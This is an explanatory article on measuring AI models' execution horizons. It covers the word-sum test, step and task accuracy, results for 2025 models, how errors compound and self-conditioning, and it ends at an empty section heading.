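# How many steps can an AI model carry out in one turn? Measuring task length and comparing models by it

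## What does it mean to measure the length of a task?

Most tests of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, coding tools and other AI agents, consist of short, separate questions and are scored by the percentage of right answers. Since 2025, researchers have paid growing attention to tests that make a task longer and longer to find the point at which a model no longer completes it reliably. They call that length a horizon.

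People use horizons to rank models and to argue about what AI agents are worth. They reason that employers often pay for human work by the hour, so an agent that can do longer tasks should be more valuable. A horizon raises questions about how the testers measured it, how much it would change if they had set up the test differently, and what it shows about the economic value of the model's work.

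### A small example

Suppose a model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to six words: apple is 5, banana 0, cherry 7, grape −4, kiwi 2 and mango −1. It also receives a list of words and must report the sum of their values. If the list contains each word once, the right answer is 9. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this dictionary as a demonstration in its instructions to models, before giving them the larger dictionary for the real test.

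Before the model receives the text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer one or a few digits. The model then writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on the instructions, the dictionary, the list and whatever the model has already written.

A turn is one input and the model's whole reply to it. A step is one elementary operation of the task, here looking up the value of one word and adding it to the running total. The tester decides how many steps go into a turn. The tester can send all six words in one message, which makes one turn of six steps, or send two words at a time and wait for the running total after each pair (5, then 8, then 9), which makes three turns of two steps each. The turn complexity, written K, is the number of steps the model must carry out in one turn, and the length of the whole task is K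 multiplied by the number of turns.

The sum is the same either way, but the model works from different information. With K = 2, the conversation already contains the totals 5 and 8, along with any mistake in them, when the last pair of words arrives. With K = 6, the model sees no intermediate totals unless it writes them out in its reply.

A tester can require the bare answer or let the model reason in writing first, with steps such as "apple makes 5, banana leaves it at 5, cherry makes 12." Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is called a chain of thought. It can help because the subtotals become part of the text that later tokens depend on. Sinha and colleagues obtained it from ordinary models by adding the line "Think step by step before answering" and by including reasoning in the worked examples. Other models, called thinking models, reason at length without such a line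 because their developers have trained them to do so by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for outputs that succeed. Their reasoning comes in a marked-off part of the same reply, before the answer, so a thinking model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning and then a single number has used only one turn.

One correct sum is weak evidence, because the same model can give different replies to the same input. Testers therefore collect many rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at one instance of a task, which here is one list of words with one set of values. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls a single attempt a "trial" in its testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

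### Planning, knowledge and execution

Sinha and colleagues introduce the task of adding up fruit through a more natural one, booking a flight. The agent has a page of search results and must pick a flight that suits the user. It might check each flight's times, baggage allowance and airline reviews, then apply any discounts or reward programmes, and finally choose by cost and travel time. Deciding on these steps and their order is planning, and carrying them out is execution. Both draw on knowledge, by which Sinha and colleagues mean information about the types of step and how to combine them.

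Suppose the agent books the wrong flight. Its plan may have left out the baggage allowance. Or the plan included it, but the agent didn't know that the cheapest fare excludes a suitcase. Or the plan and the knowledge were both sound, but around the fourteenth flight the agent carried the wrong price into its comparison. The user sees the same bad booking in each case. Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have blamed reasoning or planning for failures of execution. They suspect that execution gets little attention because it seems mundane, as people who have learned a task are usually reliable at it and even improve with practice.

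The dictionary task tests execution alone. The list of words is the plan, since each word tells the model what to look up next, and the dictionary supplies the knowledge. If the sum is wrong, the model made a mistake carrying out the steps (or put its answer in the wrong format, which Sinha and colleagues also count as an error).

Planning and execution are harder to separate in real work, where a search result may force a change of plan halfway through. Sinha and colleagues also point out that a realistic task can have several correct plans, so an agent could depart from the one it was given and still be right. This is rarely a problem with the word list, because a different word would usually lead to a different sum. But because the model is given the list, a correct sum is no evidence that it could have drawn up the list itself, however long the list is.

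### From single steps to a horizon

The table below shows an invented rollout of the six-word sum in which the model makes one mistake, adding 8 instead of 7 at "cherry".

| Step | Word | Value | Correct total | Model's total | Is this step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple | 5 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 2 | banana | 0 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 3 | cherry | 7 | 12 | 13 | no |
| 4 | grape | −4 | 8 | 9 | yes |
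| 5 | kiwi | 2 | 10 | 11 | yes |
| 6 | mango | −1 | 9 | 10 | yes |

Every total after the mistake is off by one, but the later steps are still done correctly. For example, 13 minus 4 is 9. Step accuracy is the share of single steps done correctly, whether or not the earlier steps were right. In this rollout it is five out of six. Sinha and colleagues calculate it across many rollouts for each position in the task to check whether a model is as accurate at the hundredth step as at the first.

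Task accuracy, a much stricter measure, is the share of rollouts in which the model completes the whole task correctly. The rollout in the table counts as a failure, just as it would if all six steps were wrong.

To calculate step accuracy, a tester needs to see the running totals. If all the words arrive in one turn and the model reports only the final sum, the tester can measure only task accuracy. Two mistakes can then cancel out and leave a correct answer. Sinha and colleagues drew the values in their real test from a wide range, −99 to 99, so that this would seldom happen by chance.

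Task accuracy normally falls as the list grows, since there are more places to go wrong. The horizon is the length at which it falls to a rate that the tester has chosen in advance. If A(i) is the task accuracy on a task of i steps and s is the chosen success rate, then Sinha and colleagues define the step horizon as

$$H_s = \min\{\, i : A(i) < s \,\}$$

or in words, the first length at which task accuracy drops below s.

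A model's horizon has to be reported with s, because the same results give different horizons at different success rates. Suppose a model gets the sum right in 96 of 100 rollouts when the list has 50 words, 84 when it has 100, 71 when it has 150, 52 when it has 200 and 38 when it has 250. Its 80% horizon is between 100 and 150 steps, and its 50% horizon is between 200 and 250. A report that the model "has a horizon of 210 steps" is incomplete, and would mislead a reader who compared it with another model's 80% horizon. The two rates are easy to confuse even within one paper, since Sinha and colleagues usually use 50% but use 80% for their test of a single turn.

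The useful success rate depends on what happens when the model fails. Failure in half of all attempts may be tolerable for code that a programmer can check in a minute. But in a note on the limits of its own measurements, the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) observes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect. A model used repeatedly needs a higher success rate per attempt if every attempt must succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, which has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding in all three of three attempts.

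A success rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed across tasks. A model with 50% task accuracy might succeed half the time at every task of a given length, or it might always succeed at half of those tasks and never at the others. Two lists of 200 random words are much alike, so the dictionary test should be closer to the first case. Software projects that take people two hours vary a great deal. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its results, places METR's own 50% figure between these two extremes.

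### Steps and human working time

Researchers express horizons in two units. One is a count of steps, which suits a task that repeats one operation because the tester can make the task as long as necessary without timing anyone. However, the meaning of "step" varies between tests. In *UltraHorizon* (2025), a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments, a step is an interaction with the environment, and taking notes or running Python code does not count.

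The other unit is human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR paper, rates each task by how long it takes people with the relevant expertise. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes at a chosen success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 50% time horizon as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. On this scale, picking out the shell script from four file names is a three-second task, and speeding up a financial program is an eight-hour one.

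*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that human time provides a common measure for tasks that otherwise have nothing in common. It also notes that AI systems fail at some puzzles in spatial reasoning or intuitive physics that a person can solve very quickly, yet take only moments to do other tasks that would take a person ages. The time a person needs is therefore at best a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model.

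A number of steps can't be converted into a length of time by multiplying it by the seconds a person needs for one lookup and one addition, because the two units rest on different ideas of what makes a task long. METR regards a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one problem. The long tasks it has in mind are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. By that standard, a sum of 2,000 words is not a long task, because ten people could take 200 words each and an eleventh could add up the subtotals. The step horizon in the dictionary test is a narrower measure of how many elementary operations a model can get through without the final answer going wrong.

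### Running time

Neither unit measures how long the model itself spends on the work. METR describes the 50% time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, so a "two-hour time horizon" doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours, although it can sound that way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in MIT Technology Review's view, people have often misread METR's widely shared chart of its results because the measures behind it are complex. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up.

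Running time is worth measuring, but it is different from the time horizon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked the user something or was interrupted. That duration depends on the model's speed and the user's computer as well as on the task. For example, Anthropic offers a fast mode for one of its models that generates output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. Switching it on should shorten the running time without changing the time horizon. A more capable model might even have a shorter running time than a weaker one, because it finishes the same work sooner.

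Anthropic reports these durations per "turn", meaning all the work an agent does between two messages from the user. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it repeatedly. Whenever the model calls a tool, the scaffold returns the result as a new input. If a turn is instead one input to the model and its reply, one of Anthropic's turns can contain many. In this narrower sense, the number of steps a model can carry out in one turn is the number it can carry out in a single reply, without receiving tool results or outside corrections before it answers.

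## How many steps can a model carry out in one turn?

GPT-5, a thinking model that OpenAI released in August 2025, could add up the values of 2,176 words in a single reply and get the total right at least 80% of the time. Sinha and colleagues measured this with a longer version of the fruit sum, and no other model they tested got past 432 words. They published the work in September 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

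### Building the test

The test starts from a fixed set of 100 common five-letter English words. For every rollout, a program assigns each word a whole number from −99 to 99, all equally likely, and then builds the list by drawing words at random with replacement, so a word can appear more than once. Sinha and colleagues prepared lists of 50,000 words and used as much of each as they needed. They chose short words and numbers of at most two digits to limit mistakes caused by how text is split into tokens. Because a program makes the lists, testers can always produce new ones that aren't in any model's training data.

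The prompt describes the task, gives worked examples with the six fruits in groups of two, three and six, and then lists the real dictionary of 100 entries. In the sample dictionary that Sinha and colleagues print, "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31, "doubt" is −64 and "cable" is −32, so a list of those four words should add up to −39.

The model must put its total between a pair of answer tags and write nothing outside them. A reply fails if the tags are missing or if they contain anything but a whole number. In experiments that did not allow written reasoning, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote out sums such as "39 + 51 = 90" between the tags, and Sinha and colleagues counted those replies as errors. Format errors became negligible when the Qwen3 models had thinking switched on.

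The single-turn test puts all K words into one message, and the model returns one number. Sinha and colleagues use binary search to find the largest K at which the model's sum is correct in at least 80% of rollouts. Binary search halves the range of possible answers at each stage. If a model passes with 1,000 words and fails with 3,000, the tester tries 2,000, then 2,500 after a pass or 1,500 after a failure, and continues until the remaining range is small. This takes far fewer runs than trying every length, but it relies on accuracy falling steadily as the list grows, because the tester never returns to lengths the search has ruled out.

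Sinha and colleagues gave each model the same lists, but used only 20 to 50 rollouts for the most capable models, which are expensive to run, compared with 100 for the smaller Qwen3 and Gemma3 models. With 20 rollouts, a pass means at least 16 correct sums. A model whose true accuracy at some length is only 75% would still pass about two times in five, so step counts such as 2,176 are less precise than they look.

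### Results for the models of 2025

The final version of the paper gives these results for four thinking models:

| Model | Developer | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 432 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 120 |

GPT-5's count is about five times that of Claude Sonnet 4 and eighteen times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sinha and colleagues call the gap surprisingly large. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 differ by only 48 steps, which is weak evidence that one is better, given so few rollouts. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model whose weights anyone can download, completed more than 100 steps. All of these models wrote out their reasoning first. When models didn't do this, even the largest in the comparison failed to get beyond six steps.

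Another downloadable model, Qwen3-Next, outperformed some larger models on the sum, and Sinha and colleagues think its architecture may be the reason. Most language models use only standard attention, in which the computation for each new token draws directly on all the earlier ones. Qwen3-Next combines standard attention with Gated DeltaNet, a type of layer that carries a memory of fixed size and updates it token by token. Its developers designed this combination for long inputs. The larger models it outperformed use standard attention alone, but this is only a hint that architecture matters for long execution, because models from different developers also differ in their training data and methods. A firmer test would train two models in the same way and change only the layers.

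### Where the mistakes come from

To find out which part of the task causes the trouble, Sinha and colleagues tested the parts separately over many turns:

- In the lookup test, the model receives one word per turn and returns its value. It has no total to remember.
- In the addition test, it receives two random whole numbers per turn and returns their sum, again with nothing to carry forward.
- In the running-sum test, it receives one number per turn and adds it to the total it last reported, without looking anything up.

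Models were almost perfect at lookup and at addition, even over long conversations. Their accuracy on the running sum declined slowly but stayed well above their accuracy on the full task. Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the drop in accuracy comes from managing the state, the information a model must update and carry from one step to the next (here, a single number).

The running sum alone was considerably easier than the full task, so combining it with lookups seems to matter as much as having to carry the total. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty looking things up and updating a total at the same time.

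It is less clear how far this explains failures in a single turn. In the three tests above, a new message supplied each word or number, so the model could not lose its place. A model that receives 2,176 words at once also has to keep its place in the list. It can skip a word or count one twice, and the decomposition doesn't measure those mistakes.

A later experiment also suggests that some kinds of state are much easier to maintain than others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with thinking switched off. Each record had a short code, two whole numbers and a random token. The model had to number the record, repeat its code in capitals, add the two numbers, copy the token and flag the code if it had already appeared. Serval scored these parts separately. Across 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the model never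 got the record number wrong. It did make mistakes in recognising repeated codes. Counting each run only up to its first such mistake, the rate rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to about 1.1% in the second.

The record number, like the running sum, is a state that the model carries forward. Serval sees no contradiction with the earlier results, because the number only goes up by one, while the running sum needs a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn. The count was also easy to disrupt. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, although its work on the individual records changed much less. In another experiment, Serval altered one of the model's earlier answers to make its count ten too high. The model continued from the wrong number in every run and never corrected it. When Serval put the right number in front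 of each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

Lookup can also cause errors if the entries are hard to tell apart. Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, tested models on finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a list of rules determines the next state from the current state and the action taken. The states and actions are everyday words, and a typical rule is "From cat, on action red, go to desk." The model receives all the rules and a starting state, and must report the new state after each action.

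Samiei and colleagues compared two machines with 80 rules each. One had 2 states and 40 actions, and the other had 40 states and 2 actions. The machine with 2 states was harder for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it had only two possible answers. After 50 steps, the model's task accuracy was about 50% on that machine and 100% on the other. Samiei and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble finding the right rule among 40 similar ones for the same state, but they did not test lookup on its own.

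The 50% figure may even overstate the model's ability. Samiei and colleagues describe task accuracy in two ways, as whether the current state is correct and as whether every earlier turn was correct. If they checked only the current state, a model that had lost track could score 50% on a two-state machine by guessing. Guessing is much less likely to work on a running sum, because the total can take thousands of values.

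### What a correct sum shows

The single-turn test scores only the final number. akshathmangudi (2025) opened a GitHub discussion to add the test to lighteval, Hugging Face's software for evaluating language models. A commenter there, writing as one of the paper's authors, explains that the test asks only for the final sum to keep the output to a manageable length. This also makes the task slightly easier, because the model can combine the values in any way.

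Scoring only the total lets mistakes cancel out. Two random lookup errors do so only about once in 300 cases, but mistakes are not always random. A model that skips "alarm" in one place and counts it twice in another still gets the right answer, and so does one that adds ten too much at one step and ten too little at the next. A thinking model can also notice a mistake in its reasoning and fix it before it answers. A fixed mistake doesn't matter to someone who only needs the total, but it means that a horizon of 2,176 steps is not evidence that the model carried out 2,176 steps in a row without a mistake.

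The model also does not have to carry out the steps in the order of the list. It could split the list into blocks of 50, add up each block and combine the subtotals. The dictionary has only 100 words, so in a list of 2,176 each word appears about 22 times on average. The model could therefore take a more drastic shortcut by counting how often each word occurs, multiplying each count by the word's value and adding up the 100 products. If "alarm" is worth 88 and occurs 23 times, for example, it contributes 2,024 to the total. The model would still have to go through the whole list to count the words, but it would need 100 lookups instead of 2,176, and most of its additions would only add one to a count.

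This possibility is an inference from the design, as Sinha and colleagues do not report whether any model used such a method. If some did, comparing the models would be harder, because the shortcut saves more work on longer lists. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit of 120 words, each word appears only about 1.2 times on average, so counting first would save almost nothing. At Claude Sonnet 4's limit, the average is about 4. Some of GPT-5's lead could then come from a better method for long lists rather than greater reliability at each lookup and addition. Where developers make the models' reasoning available, reading it would help to settle the question. Testers could also use a dictionary much larger than the list, so that few words repeat, or an operation in which the order matters. Sinha and colleagues did try a version with matrix multiplication, where a tally of the words would not be enough.

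Another remedy is to make the model report its progress. The first draft of the lighteval version required the model to give every running total in a single reply, separated by commas. According to the commenter, models generally find this harder and do much better when they receive the words over several turns. The commenter suggested scoring the fraction of totals that are correct, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. But a mistake makes every later total wrong unless something cancels it, so a model that slips once at the tenth word can score far lower than one that slips once near the end.

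*L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025) applies the same idea to computer programs. The model receives a short program and its inputs, and must write a trace, which records each line that runs and the new value of any variable the line changes. In one example, a list holds the numbers 9, 3, 9, 9, 7 and 8. One line removes the last number and the next adds an 8, so the trace must show a list of five numbers and then a list of six. The final list is the same as the original, so checking it alone could not distinguish a model that followed both instructions from one that ignored them, but checking the trace can. A trace also takes up more of the reply than a final answer, which limits how long a task can be.

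### Other tests of long execution

In Samiei and colleagues' finite-state machines and the programs in *L0-Reasoning Bench*, as in the word sum, the model receives the plan and only has to carry it out. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) ran a test of this kind on more recent models in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, a current state and a table of rules. Each rule specifies, for one state and one symbol, what to write on the tape, which state comes next and whether the head moves left or right. Applying one rule is called a transition.

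Lima and colleagues generated 116 random machines that stop after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 transitions. The tapes started with 8 to 64 symbols. The instructions broke each transition into seven smaller operations, such as finding the current state, finding the matching rule and replacing part of the tape. In each turn, the model carried out one transition and wrote out the whole tape, which a program then checked. A run ended at the first mistake or when the machine stopped. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

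Accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 transitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but from 60 transitions onward its accuracy was below 25%. Lima and colleagues describe this as the model predicting a correct transition only about a quarter of the time, which makes its performance sound worse than it was. Their formula for accuracy at transition $i$ is

$$A(i) = \frac{\text{number of runs with at least } i \text{ correct transitions}}{\text{number of runs that require at least } i \text{ transitions}}$$

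Since a run ends at the first mistake, the formula gives the share of runs with no mistake so far. This corresponds to task accuracy in the word sum, not step accuracy. If every transition were equally likely to go wrong, a model with a step accuracy of 97.7% would have a task accuracy of about 25% after 60 transitions.

A horizon of a few dozen transitions is not directly comparable with a horizon of 2,176 additions, although both are measured in steps. Each transition involves seven operations and an exact copy of a tape that may have more than 64 symbols. The transitions must also happen in order, and the model can't repair a wrong tape after reporting it. Lima and colleagues left almost all model settings at their defaults to test what an average user would get, so their results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 don't show what those models could do with settings that make them reason for longer.

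The models also rank differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest count of the four models in the table above, yet it came first here. Lima and colleagues note that it was also the best model in an earlier benchmark, TMBench, in which models simulate another simple kind of computing machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not face the same competitors in each case, since Lima and colleagues did not test GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 or Grok 4. Still, its rank on the word sum would have been a poor guide to its rank on Turing machines.

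Lima and colleagues ran every machine in two ways, giving the model either the entire conversation so far or only the instructions and the current tape at each turn. Models did better with the full conversation. Only GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed any runs of 128 transitions, and both did so with the full conversation. Lima and colleagues suggest that the earlier reasoning helps the model get the next transition right. Because the first mistake ended each run, the conversation never contained a wrong tape and could serve as a set of correct worked examples.

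Full conversations helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they raised its average cost per run from $0.61 to $1.71 and its total input over the 116 machines from 2 million tokens to about 54 million. Part of the increase came from runs that lasted longer before a mistake, and the rest came from sending the same text again at every turn. A task that fits into one turn avoids this repetition, which is a practical reason to care how many steps a model can carry out in a single reply.

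*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) uses a design that could separate the effect of turns from the effect of length. Its tasks include keeping several account balances up to date and applying a series of edits to a short string. It gives the agent the same operations in three forms: one instruction per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all of them in a single turn. A difference in accuracy between the first form and the last therefore can't come from a difference in how hard the operations are.

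In other tests with similar-looking scores, the model must also work out what to do. *R-Horizon* (2025) joins several problems into one query and makes them depend on each other. Even the most advanced reasoning models of the time did significantly worse on these chains. A wrong answer could come from failing to solve one of the problems or from mishandling the chain, so the result is a less direct measure of execution.

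The same is true of *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), whose figures look very low beside those for the word sum. The models had to work out for themselves which moves, from a fixed set, would turn a starting arrangement into a target arrangement. A puzzle's length is the smallest number of moves that solves it. Without tools, accuracy fell to 50% at lengths between 19 and 31 moves. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that is not a thinking model, solved 78% of puzzles of length 10, 34% at length 30 and fewer than 10% beyond length 50.

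Guo and colleagues argue that the cause is a growing rate of error in tracking the arrangement, which longer reasoning makes worse. Part of their evidence is that models with tools scored 76–94% on these puzzles, while models reasoning in text alone scored 17–42%. That fits their explanation but doesn't rule out trouble with planning, because a program can search for the moves as well as apply them. A standard search program solves these puzzles in less than a tenth of a second. GPT-5's result on the word sum shows that a horizon of 19 to 31 steps isn't a general limit on how many operations a model can carry out in text, though it may still be close to the limit for these models on puzzles of this type.

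### Runs of the word sum since publication

Others have used the word-sum task since Sinha and colleagues published it, but mostly in versions that don't produce a single-turn horizon. In the version that akshathmangudi prepared for lighteval in late 2025, each single-turn prompt is filled with words up to one of seven fixed sizes, and the model reports the final total. This gives an accuracy at each size but doesn't search for the length at which accuracy falls to 80%. There is also a multi-turn version with one, two or ten words per turn. akshathmangudi called the results of a first trial on GPT-4o "quite poor", which would be unsurprising given how few steps other models managed without thinking.

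*AI Hedonic Treadmill* (2025), a post on a personal blog, reports a larger run with the authors' code. Each model received lists of 500 words, ten per turn, with thinking switched on, and did 100 rollouts. GLM-4 32B completed 93% of the lists without a mistake, Grok 4 Fast 75%, and GPT-OSS 120B 49%. Versions of Qwen3 235B ranged from 42% to 70%. The blogger chose the models largely because they were cheap to run, and suspected a problem with the service that supplied one of them. GLM-4 32B has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), yet it beat models several times its size. But each model had to handle only ten words at a time, and its earlier totals remained in the conversation, so the 93% score doesn't show that GLM-4 32B could add up 500 words in one reply.

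The published single-turn step counts stop with the models of 2025, so the figure of 2,176 steps shows only what one model could do that year. Lima and colleagues tested two of GPT-5's successors, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, on Turing machines, but those results can't be converted into a number of words.

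## How do errors at single steps limit the whole task?

A model that adds up the values of 2,176 words and gets the right total in four out of five attempts must rarely make a mistake on any one word. Sinha and colleagues give a formula that relates accuracy at a single step to the length of task a model can complete. Their experiments contradict the formula's assumptions, but most arguments about long tasks use it in some form.

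### The horizon formula

Suppose that a model carries out each step correctly with probability p. Suppose also that p stays the same throughout the task, that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting H steps right is p multiplied by itself H times. Setting this chance equal to the success rate s gives the horizon:

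$$p^{H} = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy (p) | Mistakes | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | about 693 steps |

When p is close to 1, ln p is almost equal to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p). Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. Each percentage point of accuracy adds more steps when accuracy is already high. Going from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the 50% horizon, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 34 steps to 69.

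The formula can also be used to estimate step accuracy from the horizon. GPT-5's 2,176 steps at an 80% success rate imply a step accuracy of about 99.990%, or one mistake in roughly 9,750 steps. Claude Sonnet 4's 432 steps imply about 99.948%, or one mistake in roughly 1,940. The fivefold gap in horizon corresponds to a gap of only 0.04 percentage points in step accuracy, which a test of single steps would need many thousands of questions to detect. Nobody measured these step accuracies directly, and a model that repaired some of its mistakes could have reached the same horizon with a lower step accuracy.

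Under the same assumptions, anyone can convert a horizon from one success rate to another without knowing p, because p cancels out:

$$\frac{H_{0.5}}{H_{0.8}} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8} \approx 3.1 \qquad\qquad \frac{H_{0.5}}{H_{0.99}} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99} \approx 69$$

GPT-5 would then have a 50% horizon of about 6,760 words and a 99% horizon of about 98 words. A user who needs the right total 99 times in 100 would have to keep the lists very short, even with the best model in the comparison.

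### An optimistic and a pessimistic use of the formula

Sinha and colleagues use this formula to argue that diminishing returns can be an illusion, which gives their paper its title. Suppose a series of models has 50% horizons of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps. Their step accuracies would be 91.7%, 95.8%, 97.9%, 98.9% and 99.5%. Someone who tested only single steps would see gains of about 4, 2, 1 and then half a percentage point, and might conclude that progress was running out, although task length had doubled each time. Sinha and colleagues point to METR's finding that the 50% time horizon of leading models was doubling about every seven months, and show that such growth is compatible with ever smaller gains in step accuracy.

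The illusion depends partly on the choice of scale. The same five models have error rates of 8.3%, 4.2%, 2.1%, 1.1% and 0.5%, which looks like steady progress because the rate halves each time. The formula also gives no reason to expect that developers can keep halving it.

Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same algebra in slides for a talk at Harvard to argue that models that write one token after another are "doomed". He defined e as the probability that a token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

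LeCun lets the answer grow at a fixed error rate, whereas Sinha and colleagues lower the error rate and hold the success rate fixed. Both calculations are correct, so the dispute is about how small the error rate e can become and whether the assumptions describe real models. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether models might correct themselves. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but treats independent, unrecoverable errors as a hypothesis to test against data.

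Some data suggest that e can be tiny. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched on, sets of 24 small, independent calculations. The model got all 24 right in 99.9% of runs, writing about 54 tokens per calculation, or 1,300 in total. If e were constant, it would have to be below one in a million. Either this small model almost never writes a wrong token, or it recovers from most of its errors. In LeCun's definition, an error that the model later repairs doesn't count towards e, because the correct answer was still within reach. A model that checks its work therefore has a smaller e, and the formula sets no lower limit on e.

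### What happens over many turns

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with the simplest form of the word sum. The model received one word per turn and had to reply with only the new running total. They used four sizes of Qwen3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Google's Gemma3, with 4 to 27 billion.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant step accuracy of 99% would have given a horizon of 69 turns, while a horizon of 15 corresponds to a constant step accuracy of only about 95.5%. The model's step accuracy must therefore have fallen during the task. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by measuring step accuracy, which declined as the conversation went on.

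Larger models carried out more steps before failing. The instructions supplied all the knowledge the task required, so the larger models' greater knowledge can't explain this. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a large model may contain several internal circuits that do the same job, and that combining their outputs makes errors less likely. They did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one model family.

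### Separating long conversations from earlier mistakes

A model could become less accurate simply because the conversation gets longer. It could also become less accurate because it is reading its own earlier answers, several of which are wrong by turn 50. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, making a chosen share of them wrong, and then measuring accuracy at turn 100.

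When every earlier answer was correct, any loss of accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 had to come from the length of the conversation. The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models lost some accuracy this way, though the larger ones lost less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) stayed close to perfect.

As Sinha and colleagues put more mistakes into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, although the conversation stayed the same length. They call this self-conditioning, which means that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. It affected the three largest models too, so making models bigger solved the length problem in this test but not self-conditioning. The proposed explanation is that language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong sums is likely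 to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when the text contains good examples.

In self-conditioning, one mistake makes later steps more likely to be wrong, which breaks the formula's assumption of independence. This is different from carrying a wrong number forward. When Serval made Qwen3-8B's count ten too high, the model kept counting from the wrong number but still added one correctly at each later step.

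The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success at the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern the text contains. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn more or less afresh. When Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning, they found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

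Chain-of-thought prompting did not have the same benefit. Gemma3 models that reasoned in writing still made more mistakes when the history contained errors. This experiment was harder to control, because changing an earlier answer without changing its reasoning made the two contradict each other, so the researchers had to generate artificial reasoning with mistakes in it. The result for thinking models is also limited, as it covers only wrong answers in earlier turns. It does not show whether a mistake early in a long chain of reasoning makes later mistakes in the same reply more likely, which is what matters for a single-turn horizon.

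To look for self-conditioning outside the word sum, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agents on three benchmarks. They judged that it resembled the cause of failure in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). Typically, the agent repeated a failed action or misjudged its progress because of something it had written earlier. This evidence is weaker than the word sum results because nobody varied the history, and an agent that doesn't know how to proceed may repeat itself for that reason alone.

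### Attempts to prevent the decline

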